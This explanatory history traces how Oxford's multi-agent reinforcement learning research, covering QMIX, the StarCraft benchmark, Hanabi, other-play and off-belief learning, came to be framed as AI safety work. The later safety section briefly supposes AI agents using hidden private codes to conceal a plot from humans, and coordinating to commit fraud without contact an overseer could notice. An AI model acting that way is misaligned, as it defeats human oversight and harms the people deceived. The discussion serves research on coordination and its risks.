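# How Oxford's multi-agent learning research came to be presented as AI safety work

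## What were the Oxford groups working on before 2020?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. From about 2016, researchers at the University of Oxford combined it with deep neural networks. They wrote training algorithms, built a benchmark from small StarCraft II battles, and worked with industrial laboratories on the card game Hanabi. After 2020, several of the same people began to describe coordination failures, conflict and security among AI agents as safety problems. The StarCraft work is the best starting point for judging how much the research changed, because the researchers described in some detail what they were doing and why.

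### How agents learn, alone and in teams

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a single agent. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, picks an action and gets a number called the reward. Its rule for picking actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The programmer supplies the reward but doesn't show the agent the right actions, so the agent has to find out which actions lead to reward, including those that do so only much later.

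A classic method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as it can. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the update after each step as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is its new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. The bracket measures the agent's surprise, which is the reward plus the discounted value it now expects, minus its earlier estimate. The learning rate α sets how much that surprise changes the estimate. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, which can also estimate values for situations the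 agent has never met. A second family of methods, policy gradients, adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving actions from estimated values.

Much of the Oxford work looked for a middle ground between two ways of training a team of agents. The obvious way is to have each agent run Q-learning by itself and treat its teammates as part of the environment. But the teammates are learning too, so the environment keeps changing, and an action that worked earlier may now fail for reasons the agent can't observe. Q-learning is then no longer guaranteed to eventually find the right values. The other way is to treat the whole team as a single agent that chooses everyone's actions at once, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team.

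### One battle as a Dec-POMDP

In a full game of StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies, but the Oxford benchmark includes only the fighting. In one scenario, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which have to come close to strike. Zealots are strong against Stalkers, so the Stalkers lose if they stand still and fight. They can win by what players call kiting, which means running so that the Zealots give chase, turning to shoot, and running again. Each Stalker is a separate learning agent, while the Zealots are controlled by the game's own scripted AI, which does not learn.

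The formal model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, and its components are easy to identify in the battle.

The *state* is the condition of the whole map at one moment, which no Stalker ever sees in full. It consists of the positions of all eight units, the health and shield each has left, and the time until each Stalker can fire again.

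A living Stalker has at most ten *actions*: moving in one of four directions, stopping, or attacking one of five Zealots. The three Stalkers' choices together make the *joint action*. There are up to 1,000 joint actions, which is still manageable, but in the benchmark's largest team battle, 27 Marines against 30, each Marine has up to 35 options and the number of joint actions passes 10^41. Given the state and the joint action, a transition function (here the game engine) determines the probability of each possible next state.

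Each Stalker receives a *private observation* of the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of every unit within a radius of nine. It gets no information about units farther away, so it can't tell a distant teammate from a dead one. Its shooting range is only six, so it can see a Zealot that is too far away to hit, and it must learn to move into range before shooting.

The *reward* is one number for the whole team. By default it grows with the damage the team deals, with a bonus of 10 points for each kill and 200 for winning, all scaled so that a perfect battle earns about 20. A Stalker that draws the Zealots away while the others shoot receives the same reward as the shooters. This makes learning harder, because the agents cannot tell from the shared reward whose action earned it. The Stalkers can fail through lack of skill or poor coordination, for example by wasting shots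 on a Zealot that is already about to die, or by running in directions that leave one of them surrounded. But their goals cannot conflict, because the model's definition gives them all the same one.

A single observation is often too little to act on, since a Zealot that has just stepped out of the circle is still there. In a Dec-POMDP, each agent's policy therefore maps its whole history of observations and actions to its next action. A solution is a set of policies, one per agent, that gives the team the highest expected reward. Finding the best set is very hard. With two agents that each have two actions and two possible observations, an agent can face seven different histories over three steps. That allows 128 policies for each agent and 16,384 pairs. With a fourth step, the number of pairs exceeds a billion. Optimally solving a Dec-POMDP of finite length is NEXP-complete and takes roughly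 doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas the version with a single agent that sees everything takes polynomial time.

Researchers make the problem more tractable by giving the learning algorithm extra information during training. In *centralised training with decentralised execution*, which Amato calls the most common arrangement in the field, the algorithm can use the full state and every agent's history, because training happens in a simulator where nothing has to be hidden. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. The benchmark's rules allow the Stalkers to exchange observations, network parameters and gradients during training but not during the test. All three Stalkers come out of the same training run, so none of them ever has to fight alongside an agent it didn't train with.

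### The people and their groups

Much of this research came from WhiRL, the lab of Shimon Whiteson. Whiteson took his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2007, taught in Amsterdam for eight years and joined Oxford in 2015. According to his biography on the University of Oxford's WhiRL site, his research has applications in robotics and video games, and Waymo, the driverless-car company, bought his spin-out Latent Logic in 2019. He holds a research post at Waymo alongside his chair. Some of his group's papers open with driverless cars, which were a real line of business for Whiteson.

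Jakob Foerster did his doctorate at Oxford in these years and wrote many of the early papers with Whiteson. The multi-agent papers listed on Foerster's site begin in 2016 with work on agents that learn to communicate. Work from 2017 addresses how agents can learn from old experience when their teammates have since changed, and a 2018 paper presents a method for working out each agent's contribution to a shared reward. Foerster then went to Facebook AI Research in California and returned to Oxford in autumn 2021, as an associate professor in the Department of Engineering Science, to found FLAIR, the Foerster Lab for AI Research.

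Two University of Oxford biographies, both titled *Jakob Foerster*, describe his work on zero-shot coordination (cooperating at first meeting with a partner trained separately). The department's page describes it as a crucial step towards "human-AI coordination", while a later page on the site of the university's AI governance initiative has "safe human-AI coordination". One added word in a biography written for a governance audience can't support a broad conclusion, but it does show how little the description of a research problem has to change to move it into another field.

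Philip Torr's group worked mainly on computer vision. Torr set it up after returning to Oxford as a full professor in 2013, according to the University of Oxford's *Philip Torr* page, but was also an author on several of the multi-agent papers from 2017 onwards. Christian Schroeder de Witt is listed as an Oxford researcher on the papers for both the main algorithm and the benchmark, and later became principal investigator of the Oxford Witt Lab (OWL). The University of Oxford's *Christian Schroeder de Witt* page describes his current work as emphasising multi-agent security, meaning threats that arise from interactions among AI agents, and lists the deep MARL papers under prior work.

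Lewis Hammond came from a different background and did not work on the StarCraft papers. He was a doctoral student in computer science affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford institute that studied large-scale risks to humanity. He later became research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that funds research on cooperation among people and machines. His interests on the University of Oxford's *Lewis Hammond* page include game theory, logic and the verification of systems, and he gives the safe and democratic governance of powerful technology as his motive. He goes further on the *Lewis Hammond* page of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, where he writes that AI systems broadly more capable than humans may pose an existential risk.

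In 2026, FLAIR and WhiRL joined three groups from University College London and Imperial College London in the government-backed British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab, with Foerster as founding director, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call*.

### QMIX and the StarCraft benchmark

The early work centred on the QMIX algorithm. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018), whose six authors included Whiteson, Foerster and Schroeder de Witt, gives robot swarms and autonomous cars as motivating examples. The algorithm addresses a gap between training and acting. During training in a simulator, it can use a view of the whole map to learn a team value, Q_tot, that scores the agents' joint actions. A single unit in a battle, such as a Stalker in StarCraft II, cannot compute that value because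 it sees only part of the map.

QMIX gives each agent a value of its own, Q_a, which depends only on that agent's history, and a further network mixes these into the team value. The central condition is

∂Q_tot / ∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every agent a

The team value must never fall when one agent's own value rises. If this holds, each Stalker can pick the action it rates highest without communicating with the others, and the three actions together will also have the highest team value. The designers enforce this condition by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative. A second network computes those weights from the full state, so the mixture can change during the battle. An older method, value decomposition networks (VDN), is a special case that adds the agents' values together.

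The condition limits what QMIX can represent. Suppose two Stalkers do well if both turn and shoot, tolerably if both keep running, and badly if only one turns. The best action for each then depends on what the other does at the same instant, and no mixture that obeys the condition can represent that dependence exactly. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that QMIX still approximates such cases better than VDN does.

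A year later, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) introduced the benchmark, SMAC, in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*. The three Stalkers come from its set of battles. Eight of the paper's ten authors, including Whiteson, Torr and Schroeder de Witt, listed Oxford as their affiliation. Foerster listed Facebook AI Research, and Mikayel Samvelyan listed the Russian-Armenian University.

SMAC has 14 scenarios. In some the two armies are identical, in some the enemy has extra units, and a few require a particular trick, such as kiting, or blocking a narrow passage so that six Zealots can hold off 24 Zerglings. The score is the win rate over 32 test battles, which the agents fought without exploratory moves each time training was paused, every 10,000 steps. The researchers ran each experiment five times and reported the median. For comparison, they ran a simple script, free of the limits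 on sight, that has the whole team attack the nearest enemy until it is dead and then move on to the next. The table gives the final win rates, in per cent, for five of the scenarios. COMA is the 2018 policy-gradient method from Foerster, Whiteson and their co-authors.

| Battle | Independent Q-learning | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots against the same | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
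| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 45 | 0 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | 7 | 0 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| 27 Marines against 30 Marines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

QMIX came first or tied for first in 12 of the 14 scenarios. In one of the other two, the Stalker battle, VDN finished slightly ahead. No method worked on the hardest maps, and the researchers suspected that the agents rarely happened to try the winning manoeuvre. They offered those maps as a challenge to others and released their training software, PyMARL, along with the benchmark.

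### The reasons the authors gave

Samvelyan and colleagues begin by arguing that many real problems naturally involve several agents. Their examples are self-driving cars, autonomous drones, other multi-robot systems, network traffic, distributed sensing and energy distribution. Such systems often have to act with limited sensors and poor communication, which explains the interest in partial observation and decentralised control.

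Oxford researchers argued for a new benchmark on methodological grounds. Standard tests, such as a collection of Atari games, had helped single-agent research advance quickly. Researchers in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning mostly invented a new toy problem for each paper, sometimes one tuned to the algorithm being proposed, so it was hard to tell how much progress was real.

They also explain why they chose purely cooperative tasks, which matters most for what came later. When agents have partly conflicting interests, an agent's score depends on which opponents it plays against, and there is no neutral way to choose them. A team with one shared reward avoids this problem. They add that cooperative tasks fit the many cases in which one user runs a distributed system and can specify the goal for all of it, such as reducing traffic. They left out conflicts of interest to keep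 measurement clean, and nothing in the paper suggests that they thought such conflicts unimportant.

The paper does not give safety as a reason for the work. Its introduction, conclusion and appendices do not mention accidents, misuse, loss of control or harm from AI systems, and the future work it proposes is on harder battles with more varied units and terrain. The funders it thanks are public research bodies and technology companies. The closest it comes to the subject is its first sentence, which presents it as an advantage that deep reinforcement learning promises to solve arbitrary problems, "demanding only that a user must specify a reward function". Researchers in AI safety tend to regard specifying that function as a large part of the problem, because a system can score highly on the reward its designer wrote down and still do something the designer did not want.

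The paper's silence on safety is limited evidence of what its authors thought, because benchmark papers justify benchmarks, and a conference on autonomous agents in 2019 did not ask for a statement on catastrophic risk. At least one author did worry in public about harmful uses of the technology. Foerster's site carries an open letter to the German Social Democratic Party against armed drones, whereas the paper treats drones simply as something to coordinate. The text does show that the authors could fully motivate the research without appealing to safety, and that they chose its central simplification, the shared reward, for other reasons.

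### What was wrong with SMAC

By 2022 the best algorithms were winning nearly every battle on most of SMAC's maps, and over 600 publications had cited the benchmark. Samvelyan, Foerster and Whiteson, from the original team, then worked with Ellis, Cook and colleagues on a critique of it. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook et al., 2022) examined whether the agents needed to observe the battle at all.

In the test, agents received only the number of the current time step and their own identity. They could not react to anything, so they could only learn a fixed schedule, such as going left at step 12 and attacking enemy two at step 13. If SMAC required what a Dec-POMDP is supposed to require, these agents should have failed on every map. On four maps, including the one with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, they did as well as agents with normal sight when both used MAPPO, a policy-gradient method.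 There were only four maps in the whole benchmark where the blind agents could learn a good policy with neither MAPPO nor QMIX, and the battle of three Stalkers against five Zealots was not one of them.

The cause was too little randomness. Every battle on a given map began with the same units in the same places, so a memorised sequence of moves would nearly always work. In a second experiment, the team values of trained QMIX agents were predicted from the time step alone, with every feature of the battle hidden. The error stayed below 10 per cent in all but two scenarios.

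Hidden information also turned out to matter little in SMAC, so although the benchmark was formally a Dec-POMDP, it lacked much of the difficulty that makes that model interesting. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only when one agent sees something that is relevant to another agent's choice and that the other agent neither knows nor can infer. In SMAC the units start close together and see further than they can shoot, so whatever a Stalker needs to know is usually within its own sight range.

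SMACv2 draws the teams and starting positions at random for each battle and gives the units their true ranges from the game, with a minimum for melee units. In a harder variant, the first agent to spot an enemy can always see it within range, but its teammates may never see it, even at close quarters, so they have to infer where it is from what the first agent does. The blind agents now failed on every map, while QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their battles between equal armies and very few when 20 units faced 23.

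The researchers criticised the benchmark because they wanted a better one. They hoped the new version would "help benchmark the next generation of MARL methods", and they recommended testing on several benchmarks instead of one. An agent that ignores its surroundings and replays a script could easily have served as a warning about deployed systems, but they did not use it that way in 2022.

It is still unclear whether the SMACv2 redesign worked. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, audited 37 cooperative scenarios, including SMAC and SMACv2 maps rebuilt in a different simulator. One of their tests measured whether an agent's private information helps to predict a teammate's action beyond what the teammate's own history predicts. It did on two-thirds of the maps in each version (six of nine old maps and two of three new ones), and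 they conclude that the redesign may not have widened the gap as its designers intended. However, the audit covered only three new maps, and it describes the behaviour of agents trained with two particular algorithms, so a better algorithm might produce a different result.

In the same audit, agents with memory beat agents without it on all nine of the old maps. This may not contradict the blind agents' success, because a network with memory can count steps, and a step count was most of the information the blind agents had.

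Other researchers still use the original benchmark for its original purpose. *MA-JEPA* (2026), a paper on agents that learn an internal model of their environment, uses eight SMAC battles for its main comparison and recommends them because what happens to one unit depends strongly on what its teammates do at the same moment.

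## How did the card game Hanabi lead to a problem with a safety reading?

In the StarCraft battles, every agent fought beside partners from its own training run, so the scores didn't measure how well it would play with agents from other runs. The card game Hanabi exposed this problem. Its players share a goal but can still lose if they interpret each other's hints differently, and agents from separate training runs turned out to interpret them very differently.

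### A game with too few hints

Two to five players hold four or five cards each, facing outwards, so that everyone sees every hand but their own. The 50 cards come in five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team must build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and earns a point for each card it places, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in one teammate's hand. The team regains a token when a player discards a card or completes a stack, and loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order.

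Bard, Foerster and colleagues calculated in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to reveal the colour and number of every card the team needs, so good players use hints to convey more than their literal content. If a player learns that one of their cards is red while the red stack is still empty, they can guess that it is the red 1, because a teammate probably wouldn't have used a hint on it otherwise. A shared rule for interpreting hints like this is called a convention. Even beginners start using simple conventions in their first game. An algorithm that trains a whole team together can settle on much stranger ones, which can't be detected from the team's own score.

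### Strong teams that could not mix

Bard and colleagues first measured *self-play*, scoring agents with the partners they trained with. In the two-player game, the best hand-written bot scored 22.99 points. An actor-critic agent (a type of policy-gradient learner) averaged 22.73 after about 20 billion steps of experience, and Rainbow, a form of deep Q-learning, averaged 20.64 with far less training. BAD, a method that explicitly tracks what the players can infer from each other's moves, reached 23.92. With five players, the learning agents did much worse than the best bot, scoring 16.80 or less against its 24.89.

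The researchers then tested how agents played with unfamiliar partners. They took ten of the best actor-critic agents, each from a separate training run, added the best Rainbow agent, and had each pairing play 1,000 two-player games. Agents that scored 20 or more with themselves did far worse with other agents, and some scored essentially zero with every other partner, because their conventions clashed. One actor-critic agent used colour hints to mean that the teammate's fourth card could be discarded, while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play.

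The scoring rule made these failures look especially severe. A team that loses its third life scores zero, however many cards it has placed, so a few misread hints can erase a decent score. The agents also could not adapt to their partners. Bard and colleagues proposed letting a newcomer study ten of its teammates' games beforehand, but neither kind of agent in the experiment could use such information. The experiment therefore shows that fixed habits from separate runs clash, and leaves open how well an agent that could learn about its partner would do.

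The paper lists Foerster's affiliation as the University of Oxford but notes "work done at DeepMind". The other fourteen authors were at DeepMind or Google Brain, apart from one Carnegie Mellon researcher who did the work at Google Brain. The 2020 follow-up had four authors, including Foerster, all at Facebook AI Research. In this part of the story, "Oxford" describes where some of the researchers came from and later returned to, not necessarily where they did the research.

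Foerster began the first self-play experiments during his DeepMind internship. In a 2023 interview with the podcast TalkRL, he recalled noticing soon after these experiments that two runs of the same algorithm could produce incompatible teams. Training the agents on many human games would have pulled them towards human habits, but he chose to use Hanabi to find out which learning algorithms produce agents that can coordinate without such data.

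### Other-play and the ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, named the problem *zero-shot coordination* and specified that partners cannot agree on conventions before they meet. They asked which learning rule designers should all adopt if they cannot coordinate their agents' policies beforehand, as when several firms build driverless cars that will meet in unfamiliar traffic. The test is *cross-play*, which scores agents when they play with partners from separate training runs.

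A game with ten levers shows why ordinary training fails when agents play with partners they haven't trained with. Two players each pull one lever without talking. If they choose the same one they get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1.0 and one has a reward of 0.9. In self-play training, a pair that trains together can learn to pull the same 1.0 lever. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers from each other, so another pair will probably settle on a different one. If each run is equally likely to end at any of the nine, agents from two runs match one time in nine, for an expected reward of about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one of its kind, so two strangers who both see this can choose it and get 0.9 every time.

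The *other-play* algorithm builds this reasoning into training. Let J(π¹, π²) be the total reward that two players with policies π¹ and π² can expect. Self-play maximises J directly, whereas other-play looks for the joint policy π = (π¹, π²) that maximises

E over φ drawn at random from Φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, which are the relabellings of its states, actions and observations that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. φ(π²) is the partner's policy after one relabelling, and E is the average over all of them. In the lever game, the relabellings shuffle the nine equal levers and leave the tenth in place. A policy that always pulls a particular 1.0 lever therefore scores only 0.11 under this objective, so the best policy is to pull the 0.9 lever.

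In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so there are 120 ways to relabel them. During training each agent sees its own random recolouring, so a card that looks red to one agent may look blue to the other. A private code in which a red hint means "play your first card" stops working, because the partner may see that hint as blue.

To test the method, Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents for each of four variants, using four network designs and three runs of each. Their base algorithm, SAD, scored 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Adding other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Adding a side task instead, predicting whether a card is playable or safe to discard, raised it to 17.65, and adding both raised it to 22.07. Self-play scores stayed close to 24 throughout, so they showed almost no difference between the four variants.

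The side task helped more than other-play did, which suggests that colour codes were only part of the problem. Some private codes still work after the recolouring. One agent trained with other-play used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", so shuffling the colours made no difference to its code.

The researchers also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a strong self-play bot, without knowing anything about either. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. On the same deck of cards, the other-play bot did better 15 times, tied twice and did worse three times, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.004).

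The absolute scores are less impressive. In this test, teams kept their points after losing all their lives, which happened in 45 per cent of games with the other-play bot and 85 per cent with the self-play bot. The official rule scores such games as zero, which would have capped the averages at 13.75 and 3.75. An earlier hand-coded bot, designed to play with people, had averaged about 15 points. The self-play bot did badly with people even though it had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. So high cross-play, which Hu and colleagues call a necessary condition for playing well with people, isn't a sufficient one.

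### The 2021 critique

A year later Foerster co-wrote a critique of his own idea. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) defined the informal problem of 2020 mathematically and found that other-play does not solve it. The earlier optimality proof relied on an unstated assumption that only one best policy exists under the other-play objective.

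Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled. The players can only guess in the first round, but if they match, they can both pull the same lever again or both switch to the other one. These plans are equally good, since either guarantees a match in the second round and earns 0.5 points on average over the whole game. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they are certain to fail to match in the second round, and the average falls to −0.5.

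Relabelling the levers does not help, because "the same lever as before" means the same thing whatever the levers are called. Both plans score equally well under other-play, and separate training runs learned one or the other. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this flaw, rather than imperfect training, may explain why agents that used other-play without the side task scored more than eight points lower in Hanabi cross-play than in self-play.

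They also propose a solution, in which each designer trains many policies, scores them with a fixed function and keeps the one with the highest score. If everyone uses the same function, everyone ends up with a compatible policy. In the experiments, the function was a neural network with random weights. They prove that this approach is optimal for the formal problem.

The authors regard this success as a reason to reject the formal problem. Designers who agree beforehand on an arbitrary scoring function have agreed on a convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. The authors propose a revised setting in which designers may share high-level ideas for an algorithm but no code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague and leave the formal definition to others.

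Nobody systematically tested whether implementation details matter in practice until five years later, when Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 22 versions of other-play for Yokai, another cooperative card game. The versions differed in their network and in many small training choices. Eleven learned to play well enough to keep. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, so mixing versions barely lowered the score. This is reassuring for other-play in one game, but a single team made all the versions by changing settings. Separate firms working from a written description would probably differ in more ways.

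AI safety organisations also appear in this line of work with the critique. The acknowledgements of the 2019 and 2020 papers mention none. Johannes Treutlein, who submitted a version of the 2021 paper as his bachelor's thesis in Berlin, did part of the work as an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. He thanks three organisations for support: Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety among other causes; the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative; and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale. His co-authors Michael Dennis and Caspar Oesterheld were at Berkeley and Duke University, and Foerster was at Toronto and Facebook. None of the four listed Oxford as an affiliation, though they thank Schroeder de Witt for help with PyMARL, the software released with the StarCraft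 benchmark.

These links show that people in AI safety were supporting work on zero-shot coordination by 2021, but not that safety funders chose the subject. The support went to one student, and the paper presents the problem much as its predecessor did, as getting machines to coordinate with people.

### Off-belief learning

Other-play removes one source of private codes, and it needs a list of the game's symmetries. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Hu, Lerer and colleagues looked for a method that would prevent any such codes from forming. All seven authors, again including Foerster, were at Facebook AI Research.

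A code works only if a partner's actions depend on what the partner knows. If an agent gives red hints only when the first card is playable, its teammate will learn that a red hint means "play that card." Off-belief learning removes this dependence by training each agent as if all past moves had come from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random. Because a random player doesn't choose hints based on what it knows, a teammate who is told that a card is red can infer only that the card is red.

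The agent still expects competent play from now on, and this is what makes the method work. With π₁ as the policy being learned, the value of a situation is

V^(π₀→π₁)(τⁱ) = E over τ drawn from B_π₀(τⁱ) of V^π₁(τ)

Here τⁱ is everything player i has seen and done, and τ is a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards. B_π₀(τⁱ) gives the probability of each such history, assuming everyone has followed π₀ so far. V^π₁(τ) is the expected reward if everyone follows π₁ from then on. In Hanabi, the training program uses a second network to guess a hand that fits the evidence, simulates the next moves from that hand, and learns from the simulated result.

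In a toy game that shows the effect, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light bulb at no penalty, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. Self-play agents learned to use the bulb. In some training runs "on" meant cat and in others dog, so when agents from different runs were paired, they scored +10 about half the time and −10 the rest. Agents trained with off-belief learning removed the barrier and earned 5 points with every partner. Another method, k-level reasoning, trains each agent to respond to a less sophisticated player, starting from a random one. At its first level, Alice ended the game because she expected Bob to guess at random.

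Hu and colleagues prove that exactly one policy satisfies their equations for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in action choice. In theory, two laboratories that ran the method independently should therefore arrive at the same policy. They can also repeat the process, training a level 1 agent that treats past moves as random, then a level 2 agent that treats them as coming from a level 1 player, and so on. Each level lets the agent infer a little more from its partner's behaviour, and the resulting conventions should match because every laboratory follows the same sequence of levels.

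The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. Clone Bot, a program trained to imitate human games from an online platform, substitutes for human partners.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
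| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores nearly 21 points by taking hints literally, which shows how much of Hanabi can be played without conventions. Level 4 nearly matches other-play in self-play and scores almost twice as much when paired with Clone Bot, which imitates human play. Hu and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis that progress in zero-shot coordination carries over to play with people. The results for k-level reasoning fit that hypothesis less well, because the method did much worse than other-play in cross-play but considerably better with Clone Bot. The researchers thought off-belief learning would probably also beat other-play with real people, but the paper reports no games with human players.

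### Does cross-play predict play with people?

The question has become harder to avoid as cross-play scores have approached the maximum. Testing with people is expensive and difficult to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore trained new bots on a large collection of human games to stand in for human players. They host the bots on a controlled system and have released only 3,079 of the games, to encourage methods that need little human data. They still describe coordination between people and AI as an open challenge.

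*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) paired these bots with agents from several existing methods and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows the written conventions of a community of experienced players. "Independent PPO" in the table is a policy-gradient method in which each agent learns by itself. The high-entropy version rewards agents for keeping their choices varied during training.

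| Method | Cross-play | With human-trained bots | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Independent PPO, high entropy | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |

The high-entropy agents have almost perfect cross-play, nearly nine points above the ordinary version, but they score lower with the human-trained bots. Off-belief learning has slightly lower cross-play but does far better with the same bots, so how a method gets its runs to agree seems to matter more than how much they agree.

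All three methods do badly with Will-Hanabi because their agents have never been told the conventions it uses. Human players often agree on conventions before a game, but the original problem excludes this. Chirra and colleagues argue that the standard definition of zero-shot coordination therefore leaves out an ordinary part of human teamwork. They scored 21.97 with Will-Hanabi by having a language model turn the written conventions into a program that guided training.

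Other recent results complicate the original diagnosis. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes an agent trained by self-play whose separate runs play together about as well as each plays with itself. This suggests that self-play need not end in private codes, though the comparison used only three runs per method. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, however, Chirra and colleagues report that self-play agents score 145 with their own partners and −81 in cross-play with others. Other-play raises the cross-play score only to −3. Language models that wrote and tested their own game-playing programs scored between 155 and 172 in cross-play in the same kitchen, without any new coordination algorithm.

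The result depends heavily on the model and the set-up. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave language models the cat-and-dog game with simpler tools and found that many made the old mistake of relying on a signal whose meaning they had not agreed on. In one failed round, one model decided that "light on" naturally meant cat, while its partner decided it meant dog.

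### The safety reading and its limit

An agent that works only with its training partners may fail with people, and if it is steering a vehicle, the failure can injure someone. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Each pair learns a rule that works, but robots from different training runs crash half the time when paired. This is *miscoordination*, a failure among agents that share a goal, and it can happen without a malicious user or a badly chosen reward. Foerster's later biography could therefore use the word "safe" without any change in the research.

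Foerster saw another danger in private codes. In the TalkRL interview he said that it "might be an AI safety issue" if AI systems exchanged obscure information with each other. He suggested that something like off-belief learning could one day hold language models to the literal sense of their messages, so that talk of raising GDP could not conceal a plot against humanity. He was suggesting future work, two years after the method appeared. Literal communication also had a drawback in Hanabi. Level 1, the only level of off-belief learning that avoids drawing inferences from a partner's choices, scored about three points less with Clone Bot than level 4 did.

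Agents can, however, coordinate well on a bad goal. In Hanabi, the rules set the goal and every player shares it. Foerster noted in the same interview that a robot helping a person does not know exactly what that person wants, a difficulty that Hanabi leaves out. Other-play and off-belief learning make agents better at earning whatever reward their designers specify, so an agent with excellent cross-play could also be very good at helping to commit fraud. The skill might even help harmful agents avoid detection, since agents that can cooperate when they first meet need no earlier contact that an overseer could notice.

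Even the narrower claim that such agents would be safe partners for people who share their goal remains unproven. In the impact statement of their 2026 study of coding agents, Chirra and colleagues, including Whiteson and Foerster, warn readers not to conclude from these simulated games that the agents would work safely or well with people in the real world.

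## What did the Cooperative AI agenda ask researchers to do?

Hanabi's players share a goal, so researchers studying the game could set aside the question of whose interests an agent serves. In 2020 a group led from a different part of Oxford urged AI researchers to also study cases where interests differ. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field called Cooperative AI, defined as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare.

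### A governance researcher and DeepMind

Allan Dafoe, the lead author, came from political science and worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the Future of Humanity Institute. His seven co-authors all listed DeepMind as an affiliation, and Kate Larson also listed the University of Waterloo. The authors date their first draft to August 2019, the year of the StarCraft and Hanabi benchmarks, and the published version to 15 December 2020.

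The agenda was therefore connected to Oxford through a governance group, not through the labs that trained agents. In their acknowledgements, Dafoe and colleagues thank the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord and AI safety researchers such as Jan Leike and Rohin Shah, but don't mention Whiteson, Torr, Schroeder de Witt or Foerster. The contact with MARL came mainly through DeepMind. Edward Hughes, the second author, had worked with Foerster on the Hanabi benchmark. The agenda cites that benchmark and other-play as work on common ground, the background knowledge two parties need before one can understand the other's message.

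### Beyond the shared reward

Dafoe and colleagues sort situations by how far the players' interests agree. Players have pure common interest when whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's, as in a Dec-POMDP, and pure conflict when one player's gain is always another's loss, as in chess. Situations in between are *mixed-motive*. Cooperation is possible in every situation except pure conflict.

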